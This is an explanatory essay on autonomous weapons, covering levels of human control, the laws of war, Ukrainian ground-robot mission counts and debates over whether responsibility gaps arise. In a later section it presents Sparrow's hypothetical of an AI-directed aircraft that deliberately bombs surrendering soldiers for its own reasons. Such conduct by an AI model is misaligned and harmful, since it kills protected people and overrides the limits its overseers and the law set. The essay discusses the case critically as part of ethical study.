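# Robots or soldiers: lives saved and accountability lost when machines decide to kill

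## What does it mean to let a machine decide to kill?

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human input. Navies and armies have had such weapons for decades, mostly as last-second defences against missiles. Cheap drones and better image recognition now make it practical to use them against vehicles and people too, and people have long disagreed about whether anyone should. Supporters argue that these weapons let soldiers stay away from the front and might shoot more carefully than frightened people do. Critics reply that when such a weapon kills the wrong person, there may be nobody to hold responsible. A fair test of either claim compares the machines with soldiers as they actually behave, including their errors and unpunished crimes.

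### One attack, carried out in four ways

Suppose an army wants to destroy a truck that is taking ammunition to the front.

A soldier could lie on a hill above the road with a missile launcher and fire when the truck comes. He risks getting shot, but he can see what is around the truck and hold off if a bus pulls alongside.

Or the army could fly an armed drone over the road while an operator fifty kilometres away watches the video and fires. The drone is a remote-controlled weapon, meaning it has no crew and a human chooses its target from a distance. The operator is much safer, but sees only what the camera shows.

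In the third version, software searches hours of drone footage, marks the truck as a probable ammunition carrier and shows it to an officer, who approves the strike. Software that proposes or ranks targets for a human to approve is called a decision-support system.

In the fourth case, someone launches a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target to dive into) with a description of a type of truck, a stretch of road and a time limit. An hour later its sensors detect a matching shape, and it dives without any human having looked at that particular truck.

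Only the last of these is an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the laws of war, describes how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Once activated, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a kind of vehicle. The user does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. A weapon can work this way without AI, as a landmine does. A drone that only steers itself, or locks on to a target that a person has already picked, is not an autonomous weapon.

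The phrase "the machine decides to kill" is slightly misleading. The ICRC insists that the decision to launch is always a human one. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reaches a similar conclusion from military doctrine, in which selecting a target means narrowing down a pool of candidates in stages. He notes that the Pentagon, the ICRC and the chair of the UN expert group on these weapons all base their definitions on the word "select", but there is no agreed account of what selecting includes. On his analysis, the operator typically picks a category and the weapon finds a member of it. People hand over the last step, from "trucks of this kind" to "this truck", when somebody might have noticed children in the back.

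### Five levels of human control

The four versions are points on a scale. The usual scale comes from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, chair of a campaign group for robot arms control. In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey (2018) adapted it from research on how people supervise machinery.

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | The ideal |
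| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects even level 3, where a human must approve any attack, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. He cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. Operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate when the computer's recommendations were wrong. At level 4, the attack goes ahead unless someone objects within a limited time. Sharkey's example is the US Patriot air-defence system, which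 shot down a British and an American aircraft during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

Level 1 is a demanding standard for people too. It requires full awareness of the target area, time to think, and a way to call off the attack. Sharkey himself says that stress disrupts deliberate reasoning, so a soldier on the hill who is under fire may fall well short of this standard.

The boundaries are also not always clear. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a zone, though its commander can switch it off. The entry classes the gun as autonomous rather than supervised because it both selects and engages targets, and because a human monitors and reacts so much more slowly than the gun. By the same reasoning, a level 4 weapon usually counts as autonomous, since it needs no further input to fire even though a human can veto the attack.

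Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, are less strict than Sharkey about how much control is acceptable. They want levels 1 and 2 as the default but would allow levels with less human control as exceptions that states agree on, for instance against incoming missiles. Both proposals are based on the demand for meaningful human control, which means that people must keep enough knowledge of an attack, and enough power over it, to answer for it.

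### The rules an attack has to meet

Three rules of international humanitarian law govern all four versions of the truck attack.

Distinction means attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight are also protected. If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must presume that the person is.

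Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee. Some civilian deaths are therefore lawful. A wrongful killing is one that the laws of war or morality forbid, whether it was intentional or caused by error.

Following the other two rules requires precautions. Whoever plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that keep civilian harm low, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

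The ICRC holds that the user of an autonomous weapon must check at activation that every strike it could make would be lawful, across the whole area and period of its use. That is feasible only under tight limits. A submarine has a distinctive sonar signature and stays a military objective, but a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed looks just like one a family is fleeing in. People are harder still, because a soldier putting down his rifle to surrender may look much the same to a sensor as one about to shoulder it. Sari argues instead that the duty to verify attaches to the actual person or object attacked, so nobody can discharge it in full at activation. If he is right, some of the checking has to come later, when only the machine can do it unless a human is supervising.

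### Four things that can go missing

Suppose the loitering munition hits the family's truck. Accountability means that someone has to explain the act and be blamed, punished or made to pay compensation for it. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four losses that people tend to treat as one.

One is blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability. It is fair to blame someone for a harm only if they intended it, or could have foreseen and prevented it. The officer who launched the munition, the programmer and the manufacturer may all truthfully say that they could not have predicted the harm. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases like this, where blame seems called for but no person can fairly be blamed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that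 people who can expect to escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that victims are less likely to receive compensation.

Even if someone is held responsible, those affected may still not get an explanation. The family's relatives may want reasons more than someone to blame. If the munition used a learned image classifier, the officer cannot tell them why it classified the truck as military, and the munition's designers may not know either.

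Explanation to the public is more formal. Officials owe it to a forum, such as a parliament, that can question them, pass judgement and impose consequences. Secrecy and outsourcing hinder this accountability as much as opaque software does, because private contractors are not politically accountable and may refuse to disclose how their systems work.

Active responsibility, the last kind, means taking care in advance. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of military personnel who know they must use a new AI weapon lawfully but use it unlawfully because nobody trained them properly or because they could not resist pressure from their superiors.

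One of these four problems can be solved without the others. An inquiry might establish and publish why the sensor failed, which would give the public an explanation but still leave nobody to blame. All four can also arise without robots. Large bureaucracies have long caused harms to which many people each contributed a little, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think AI makes that problem worse in some respects and more visible in others.

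### The trade-off, premise by premise

Amoroso and Tamburrini set out the main arguments for and against autonomous weapons separately. Joined together, and with the unstated steps filled in, the case for accepting the trade runs like this:

1. In a given battle, sending autonomous weapons in place of soldiers means that fewer soldiers die, and perhaps fewer civilians.
2. Some of the wrongful killings that remain will be ones for which no person can fairly be blamed.
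3. For some of these, existing law will not punish anyone or make anyone pay.
4. When human soldiers kill wrongfully, someone usually does answer for it.
5. So replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons gives up accountability in exchange for lives. (From 1 to 4.)
6. No available rule or design would keep both.
7. Deaths elsewhere, for example in wars that governments would otherwise not have started, do not cancel out the lives saved in battle.
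8. Saving those lives matters more than having someone to answer for the deaths that remain.
9. So states may use autonomous weapons. (From 5 to 8.)

Many opponents accept premises 1 to 5 but reject 8. Others dispute 7 for reasons that Amoroso and Tamburrini list: an arms race, weapons in the hands of terrorists and oppressive regimes, and less reluctance to go to war when fewer soldiers are at risk. Premise 4 gets much less attention than it should. If soldiers and commanders seldom answer for wrongful killings now, then using autonomous weapons would sacrifice less accountability than the argument implies.

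Premise 1 also needs care, because it combines two claims. A remote-controlled weapon already takes the soldier out of danger, so where the radio link works, the soldier's safety is no reason to make the weapon autonomous. Autonomy would have to bring some other benefit. Amoroso and Tamburrini report the standard suggestion that machines will aim more accurately and, with no instinct for self-preservation, can risk holding their fire. Autonomy might also be useful where the link fails. ARI, a US policy group, calls jammed or severed communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but adds that nobody can then recall a weapon that is making a mistake.

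Amoroso and Tamburrini extend the debate to AI judges. They weigh the promise of more impartial and uniform rulings against the risk that case law stops responding to changes in public opinion, and they ask who is to blame for a wrongful decision.

### What is in use at the end of 2026

Autonomous weapons that target objects are in confirmed, routine use. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships from missiles, entered service in 1980, and according to Sari, more than twenty other states have adopted it from the US Navy. It searches for targets, tracks them, fires and checks the result without operator input during the engagement. ARI also lists the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and Harpy-type loitering munitions. According to the ICRC, militaries typically use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human supervisor can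 almost always step in. Mines are the main exception, and treaties now restrict or ban them because of the harm they have done to civilians.

Decision-support systems have spread further into ordinary targeting. ARI cites reports that during the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Anthropic's Claude model inside a targeting system called Maven and struck targets faster than human analysts alone could have managed. The same operations produced documented targeting errors. ARI considers it unclear whether the analysts could assess the software's recommendations, which is the concern Sharkey raises about level 3.

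So far, there are only claims that autonomous weapons have hunted people. In June 2026 the head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center described a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and switched to a mode that attacked any target they detected in a set area. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. A Ukrainian commander said in the same coverage that his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, with people making the key decisions. *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026), from the German broadcaster ntv, places the test near Bakhmut and treats the story as a manufacturer's assertion, which seems right because the man telling it sells drones.

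The second claim concerns three civilians killed by debris in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station hit a wall. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), which cites a New York Times report. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) adds that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, a type not sold in Russia but available through resellers. The headline states the autonomy as fact, but it is a finding by one side in the war. The onboard computer shows that the drone could have processed images by itself, but it doesn't show who picked the petrol station.

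Whatever happened in these two cases, the pressure is towards more autonomy. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, fears that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely. The United States is reorganising its forces around uncrewed weapons as well. A Pentagon memo of 30 November 2026, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, sets 1 October 2027 as the date by which a new Autonomous Warfare Command should reach initial operational capability. The Pentagon is to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, though the two officials behind the memo wrote that if legislation does not come, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". (Nine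 days earlier, governments at a UN arms conference had agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons.)

The command's name suggests more autonomy than its mission statement does. The statement is about quickly building "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and "winning the cost exchange". It doesn't specify a level of human control, so it would cover a remote-controlled drone just as well as one that picks its own targets.

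## Whose lives do robots save?

Replacing a soldier with a robot changes the risk to soldiers on the robot's side, nearby civilians and the enemy. The evidence about the robot's own side is by far the best, but nearly all of it comes from one army, which has good reasons to publicise it. Claims about civilians rest mostly on argument, and hardly anyone has tried to count the enemy lives that robots save.

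### The duty not to waste soldiers' lives

The best-known argument for sparing soldiers comes from *Moral Predators*, a 2010 article by the philosopher Bradley Jay Strawser. Strawser argues that a person who orders someone to do something worthwhile must not expose them to a risk of death unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that no safer method could. In the simple case of bomb disposal, it is wrong to send a technician if a robot can deal with the bomb as well. He thinks the same principle applies to armed drones, so if an attack is justified and a drone can carry it out as well as a crewed aircraft, the army has a duty to use the drone.

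The duty lapses if the attack is unjust, or if the safer method makes it less just, for instance because a drone operator is worse than a pilot at telling civilians from combatants. The army has met the duty once the soldier is out of danger, whoever or whatever then picks the target. Strawser was writing about remote-controlled aircraft. In 2015, with Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, he argued against autonomous weapons on the ground that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, however accurate it is.

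Manufacturers use a looser version of Strawser's principle. A co-founder of Foundation, a company developing robot soldiers, has spoken of "a moral imperative to put these robots into war", according to a column in the Washington Examiner, *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026). The column also cites CNBC reporting that the robots will need to make fully autonomous decisions in some time-critical situations. Strawser's principle doesn't justify that autonomy without a further argument.

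That remote control already removes the soldier is half of the reply that the philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of Sharkey's campaign group, makes to defenders of autonomous weapons. Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, gives the example of Predator and Reaper drones, which fly largely by themselves while people make every decision to fire. (The other half of his reply concerns civilians, and comes below.)

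### What Ukraine's robots do

Small attack drones have made the strip near the Ukrainian front too deadly for ordinary vehicles. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how supplies used to pass from trucks to pickups, then to motorcycles or all-terrain vehicles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Wounded men came back the same way. Some soldiers have had to walk as far as 25 kilometres to reach or leave a position. Ukraine now sends ground robots over much of that last stretch.

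The Ministry of Defence's monthly counts have risen about elevenfold in a year.

| Month | Ground-robot missions |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2,900 |
| January 2026 | 7,511 |
| March 2026 | 9,072 |
| May 2026 | 14,059 |
| August 2026 | 25,136 |
| October 2026 | 31,398 |
| November 2026 | 31,769 |

The first figure comes from NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026), and those for January to October come from Ukrinform's *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (2026). The last comes from UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* (2026), which gives a total of 203,019 missions from January to November. The number of units with ground robots also grew, from 67 in November 2025 (NDTV) to 230 by June 2026 (UNITED24 Media, *Ukraine's Robot Army Has Already Completed 50,000 Battlefield Missions This Year*,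 2026).

Most of this work is transport. Bidochko reports that about 95 percent of robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade are supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat. The brigade's monthly robot deliveries rose from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later, and it says robots now carry out all its evacuations of the wounded and the dead.

The evacuations are the clearest examples of robots sparing people. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days. The Russians destroyed six robots on their way to him, and the seventh covered 64 kilometres and brought him back alive. The six failed attempts cost only money, but they would have been a catastrophe if rescue teams had made them. Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, commanders judged a route too heavily mined and too exposed for a conventional vehicle, so they sent a robot about 12 kilometres each way over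 12 hours. An attack drone hit it and it briefly lost contact, but the casualty survived.

Robot assaults are rarer but more newsworthy. In August 2024, Ukrainian special forces crossed the Black Sea to raid the Kinburn Spit. In July 2026, an uncrewed boat instead landed a robot there, which engaged targets using a remotely operated machine gun and AI-assisted targeting. Another machine-gun robot reportedly held a position for about 45 days, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

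The largest such attack took place near Lyman, where Ukraine used 28 armed ground robots, some with grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and some packed with explosives. This account comes from Russian sources, relayed by Defense Express in *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. According to the Ukrainian channel 24 Kanal, remote control avoided any loss of personnel. The assault failed, however, and Axe (2026) concludes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won. Many infantry would probably have died in the same attack, but the robots saved lives only if a commander would otherwise have ordered infantry into it.

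### How many soldiers is that?

Nobody has published a figure for how many soldiers robots have replaced or how many lives they have saved. President Volodymyr Zelensky came closest when he said, after some 22,000 missions in three months, that "lives were saved more than 22,000 times" (quoted by 404 Media in *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots*). That would be true only if each mission would otherwise have killed a soldier. The ministry is more careful in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026), which says each mission represents lives "potentially saved".

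Estimating how many lives these missions saved requires knowing the chance that a soldier making the same trip would have died, and that number isn't public. At a hypothetical chance of 1 in 100, the year's 203,019 missions would have saved about 2,030 lives, and at 1 in 1,000, about 203. Both estimates assume that soldiers would otherwise have made every trip. A brigade that moves ten times the tonnage by robot is surely making some deliveries it would never have attempted on foot, and heavy aerial drones already bring nearly all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

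Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has estimated that units that actively use ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026. The Lowy Institute reports this estimate and his suggestion that the reduction might eventually reach 80 percent. Both figures are his forecasts of the maximum reduction.

The mission counts deserve moderate trust. Units log each mission in Delta, the army's battlefield software, and specialists from Brave1, a government defence-technology body, verify it. The unit then earns points towards new equipment (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). Units therefore have a reason to log everything they can, and Brave1 belongs to the same government that publishes the totals. However, the ministry's count for July fell from 19,969 in August to 19,935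 in November, which looks like a correction and is some evidence that records are checked. The categories are less consistent. In *Over 7,000 missions in January*, the ministry described that month's total as combat and logistics missions, but its later lists put January under logistics and evacuation.

Ukraine's figures for Russian robots show why wartime counts need to be treated with caution. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, notes that the General Staff's tally was 3,213 for the whole period since 2022. "Hit" may include robots that survived, which could explain some of the difference. In the same announcement, Ukraine says that robot losses are forcing Russia to use troops and armour for supply runs again. If so, robots had been replacing people on the Russian side as well.

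### What autonomy adds to remote control

None of these missions required a machine to choose its own target. Autonomy could save more lives where the enemy jams the radio link, and a small example with invented numbers shows how much this benefit depends on jamming.

Suppose an army has 100 dangerous missions to carry out. If soldiers do them all, 10 soldiers die. If robots do them all, 1 soldier dies, perhaps a technician whom a shell hits at the launch site. Now suppose that jamming stops remote control in 40 of the missions and soldiers must do those. The expected deaths are

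60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.10 = 4.6

Remote control saves 10 − 4.6 = 5.4 lives. Robots that need no radio link could also do the other 40 missions, cutting deaths to 1, so autonomy saves another 3.6. More generally, if jamming stops a share *j* of the missions, remote control saves 9(1 − *j*) lives and autonomy saves another 9*j*.

| Missions jammed (out of 100) | Deaths with remote control | Lives remote control saves | Further lives autonomy saves |
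|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 8.2 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 9.0 |

Autonomy contributes the larger share only when jamming stops more than half the missions. The example also favours autonomy by assuming that the army can neither postpone a jammed mission nor steer the robot through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect.

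It also does not distinguish between autonomy in navigating and autonomy in choosing whom to shoot. A supply robot needs only the first. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian ground robot that covered almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, along a route its unit had scanned beforehand. This left its crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones. Such a robot ought to depend much less on its radio link.

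If 2 percent of missions in the invented example are combat, as in the 3rd Assault Brigade, and jamming affects every kind equally, then fewer than one of the 40 jammed missions involves shooting at anybody. Self-driving robots would save about 3.5 of the 3.6 lives, and letting robots choose their targets would save the remaining 0.07. The last figure is too low if combat missions are much more dangerous than supply runs, as they presumably are. But a combat mission would have to be 49 times as dangerous as a supply run for autonomous targeting to save as many soldiers as autonomous driving. It isn't absurd to think an infantry assault is that much more dangerous than two men carrying batteries. Still, the example shows that little of the Ukrainian record supports autonomous weapons as such, even if it strongly supports robots.

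### What killing does to the people who do it

Killing can also harm the soldiers who do it. Shira Maguen and colleagues studied 2,797 US soldiers returning from Iraq and reported in 2010 that 40 percent had killed someone or been responsible for a killing. Those soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more alcohol abuse and more anger than the others, even after the researchers controlled for how much combat each soldier had seen.

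Remote control seems to reduce the psychological harm of combat without removing it. In a survey of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, published in 2014 by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues, 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with the 10 to 18 percent they cited for troops returning from deployment. In 2013 Jean Otto and Bryant Webber reported from medical records that 8.2 percent of 709 drone pilots had a recorded mental health problem, against 6.0 percent of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, but the difference disappeared once they adjusted for factors such as age and previous deployments.

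So a drone pilot fares about as well as a pilot in a cockpit, and probably better than a soldier on the ground. Medical records may understate the problem, because a diagnosis can end a flying career. These operators also flew large aircraft from well-protected bases, so the results may not apply to a Ukrainian drone pilot who works near the front and kills far more often.

Autonomous weapons might spare people from having to choose a particular victim. But an officer might also learn afterwards that the weapon she launched had hit a family, and have no memory of a decision she could defend. There seem to be no studies either way, which is unsurprising because so few people have used such weapons against human targets.

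Some critics think killing in war is permissible partly because the killer bears a burden, and they object to machines because machines can't suffer. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that such critics overstate how much soldiers think about the consequences of killing. Maguen's results show that killing weighs on many soldiers afterwards, but not that this burden makes them more careful beforehand, which the critics would need to show.

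### Would a calm machine spare more civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could save civilian lives. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and related papers, he starts with how soldiers behave. A US Army survey in Iraq in 2006 found that about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

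Arkin argues that a machine has no anger, fear or need to protect itself, so it can wait for certainty before firing. It can combine information from more sensors than a person could follow. It also lacks the human tendency, under stress, to fit new information to existing expectations, which he thinks contributed to the US warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. His design adds an "ethical governor", software that compares each proposed attack with coded rules from the laws of war and blocks those that break them. He expects such machines to do better than soldiers, though not to be perfect.

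Heller goes further and predicts that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers ever have or will. On his account, critics compare the machine with someone who sees accurately, reasons well under fire and keeps his temper, and decades of psychology show that no such soldier exists. Biases, exhaustion, stress and prejudice all distort decisions in combat. He also denies that compassion is the safeguard critics take it for, since the law doesn't require it, it can lead to bad outcomes, and anger and stress do more harm than compassion does good. (He holds as well that critics exaggerate the gaps in accountability, and that their best argument is that lower losses make wars easier to start.)

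Heller is right to compare robots with real soldiers, but evidence that soldiers perform badly does not show that robots would perform well. Their errors also differ, because a frightened soldier's mistake is his own, whereas a fault in a target profile goes into every copy of the weapon. In 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, granted that a programmer could make a robot behave "more ethically and far more cautiously" than a human, but asked what would happen if nobody could make it do so reliably in battle. Asaro, who quotes him, doubted that machines would ever have more than very limited abilities to learn. That doubt now looks weak. The difficulties Asaro quotes from Paul Scharre, a Pentagon policymaker, are more convincing today: enemies who adapt, failing communications, and situations the designers did not foresee.

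The second half of Asaro's case for keeping people in charge is a better reply to Arkin. If software can tell a civilian from a combatant more accurately than a soldier can, it can advise a human who makes the decision. Asaro wants research money to go into improving the ethical performance of human decision-makers. This arrangement would keep several of the benefits Arkin describes. A remote operator can wait to be sure because nobody is shooting at her, and software can combine data from many sensors for her. But she may still act out of anger or show the automation bias that Cummings found in missile operators. The proposal also needs time and a working communications link, so it is weakest where jamming is heavy or an attack unfolds in seconds.

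No published count compares wrongful civilian deaths per attack for autonomous weapons and for soldiers in similar fighting, so the record so far does little to settle whether robots save civilians. The evidence on remotely controlled weapons is unfavorable. Larry Lewis, an analyst with access to classified US data on Afghanistan, reported in 2013 that over one year drone strikes there were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. UN human rights monitors counted 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine up to the end of April 2025, mostly in Russian attacks. These drones normally give the pilot live video, so poor visibility explains only some of the casualties. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson were crimes against humanity.

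Both sides of the debate can cite the Kherson attacks. Arkin and Heller might point out that the pilots were human and showed no mercy, even though they could see their targets clearly and were safe themselves. But a machine without malice still attacks whatever its owner's target profile describes, and an army that hunts civilians is unlikely to install an ethical governor.

Defenders of autonomous weapons sometimes compare them with landmines instead of soldiers. This is an easier comparison, because almost any sensor can distinguish targets better than a landmine can. The Washington Examiner column quotes a co-founder of Anduril, a US weapons company, asking where the moral high ground is in a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. The column also describes ASIMOV, a US government programme to develop benchmarks for how ready autonomous systems are to handle ethically difficult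 situations. The columnist objects that just war theory requires a human to make such judgements. Even so, testing soldiers and machines in the same scenarios would provide a comparison that nobody now has.

Asaro also warns that these weapons may shift risk from combatants to civilians. In the 100-mission example, autonomy saved 3.6 soldiers over 40 jammed missions. If the autonomous robots killed one more civilian for every eleven of those missions than soldiers would have, that would cancel the gain, even if a soldier's life and a civilian's count equally.

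### The enemy's soldiers

Enemy soldiers are usually lawful targets, so most accounts of lives saved leave them out. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence counts their casualties as an achievement. In *Defence Forces of Ukraine inflict record russian casualties in October* (2026), it claims that 54,400 Russians were killed or wounded that month, and celebrates this as the highest monthly total of the war. Ground robot missions in October also far exceeded their previous record. Nearly all those missions were supply runs, so they don't explain the record casualties, but there is no sign that an army with more robots inflicts fewer casualties.

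Robots may save some enemy soldiers by giving them a chance to surrender. Three Russians surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, according to the Lowy Institute. In April, Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a Russian position using only drones and robots, and that the defenders had surrendered, Euromaidan Press reported in *No infantry* (2026). There is also plenty of footage of Russians surrendering to flying drones, according to 404 Media.

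A nervous infantryman who sees a figure move in a trench may shoot first, because waiting could kill him, while a robot's operator risks only a machine. This is Arkin's point about self-preservation, and these surrenders to robots are probably the best real evidence for it. But the robots seem to have been remote-controlled by people who could see on camera that raised hands meant surrender. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise that itself.

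## Can it happen that nobody is morally responsible?

An autonomous weapon that fails to recognise raised hands may kill people who are surrendering. A soldier who did that knowingly would be to blame for a war crime. When a weapon does it, a person is to blame only if they could have acted differently and so changed what happened (the control condition), and knew what they were doing or should have known (the knowledge condition). A driver whose brakes suddenly fail lacks control, and few people would blame him unless he had skipped having the car serviced. Few would blame a nurse who injects the wrong drug because the factory mislabelled the bottle, since the nurse lacks knowledge, unless the nurse had ignored a recall notice.

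Both conditions are harder to meet with AI because, as Kiener (2025) observes, the systems that perform best tend to be the hardest to control and understand.

### Machines that go on learning

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies what its product will do, and anyone who then uses it as intended accepts responsibility for the results. The person who lights a candle is responsible if it burns down a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Sometimes nobody is at fault, as when a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole because a sandstorm hides the hole and radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society then bears the loss.

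Now suppose the rover learns. It films each stretch of ground, stores an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses these estimates to choose its route. Then it drives into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound, and that the rover acted on experience it had gathered on Mars.

Matthias also describes office lifts that learn traffic patterns by trial and error. One leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach their minimum, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning. The lifts can't learn this way without making errors, so the designer has to permit some. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame designers for errors they could neither predict nor prevent,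 and unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines, which leaves a responsibility gap.

Much depends on whether a machine keeps learning while people use it, as the rover and the lift do. If a manufacturer trains a weapon's image classifier and then freezes it, the army can test exactly what it will launch. Nobody can read off what a neural network has learned, as Matthias points out, but testing does give an error rate. In a footnote he denies that an error rate helps. Even if 97 percent of lifts run within 1 percent of their optimum, he writes, that does not rule out errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility. Much of the later debate is about whether he is right.

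### A weapon that bombs men who have surrendered

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes the problem to war. He imagines an aircraft under the direction of a sophisticated AI. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that this was not a mistake. The AI understood the situation and had its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or that it wanted revenge for the robots they had destroyed. His argument runs like this:

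1. Fighting a war justly requires that it be possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers are not responsible for whom it kills.
3. Nor is the officer who sent it.
4. Nor is the weapon itself.
5. So nobody is responsible. (From 2 to 4, if there are no other candidates.)
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons. (From 1 and 5.)

Sparrow defends premise 1 mainly by appealing to respect for the enemy. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He adds that if nobody were responsible, there could be no war crimes trials, which would make wars worse. He accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault, but he condemns weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is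 wrong with anti-personnel mines.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army has taken on the risk. A weapon that learns may also make choices that reflect its experience more than its original program. Sparrow compares the programmers of such a weapon to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

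The officer is a harder case. Artillery officers know that shells go astray, and they are responsible for the people those shells kill. Sparrow grants that an officer who launched a merely unpredictable autonomous weapon would be responsible in the same way. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its targets is different, because the officer's orders influence its choices without determining them. At some point, he argues, it becomes unfair to punish the officer for those choices.

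Sparrow argues that holding the machine responsible makes sense only if people could punish it, and punishment requires suffering. Docking its wages or giving it electric shocks would not be enough. Its suffering would have to matter enough that people would feel they had seriously wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to the front would not spare anyone, since losing it would be as bad as losing a soldier.

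Sparrow finds a precedent in child soldiers. Children make their own decisions, so the adults who send them into battle do not fully control them, but the children understand too little to bear full responsibility. He expects autonomous weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it would then sometimes punish her unjustly for things she could not control. Holding nobody responsible would also be unjust.

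He thinks requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because battles are getting faster, enemies will attack the radio links, and a country that removes the human will have an advantage. Decision-support systems can raise the same question as autonomous weapons even with a human in charge. A pilot may fire because software has wrongly marked an aircraft as hostile, and it is then unclear who should be held responsible.

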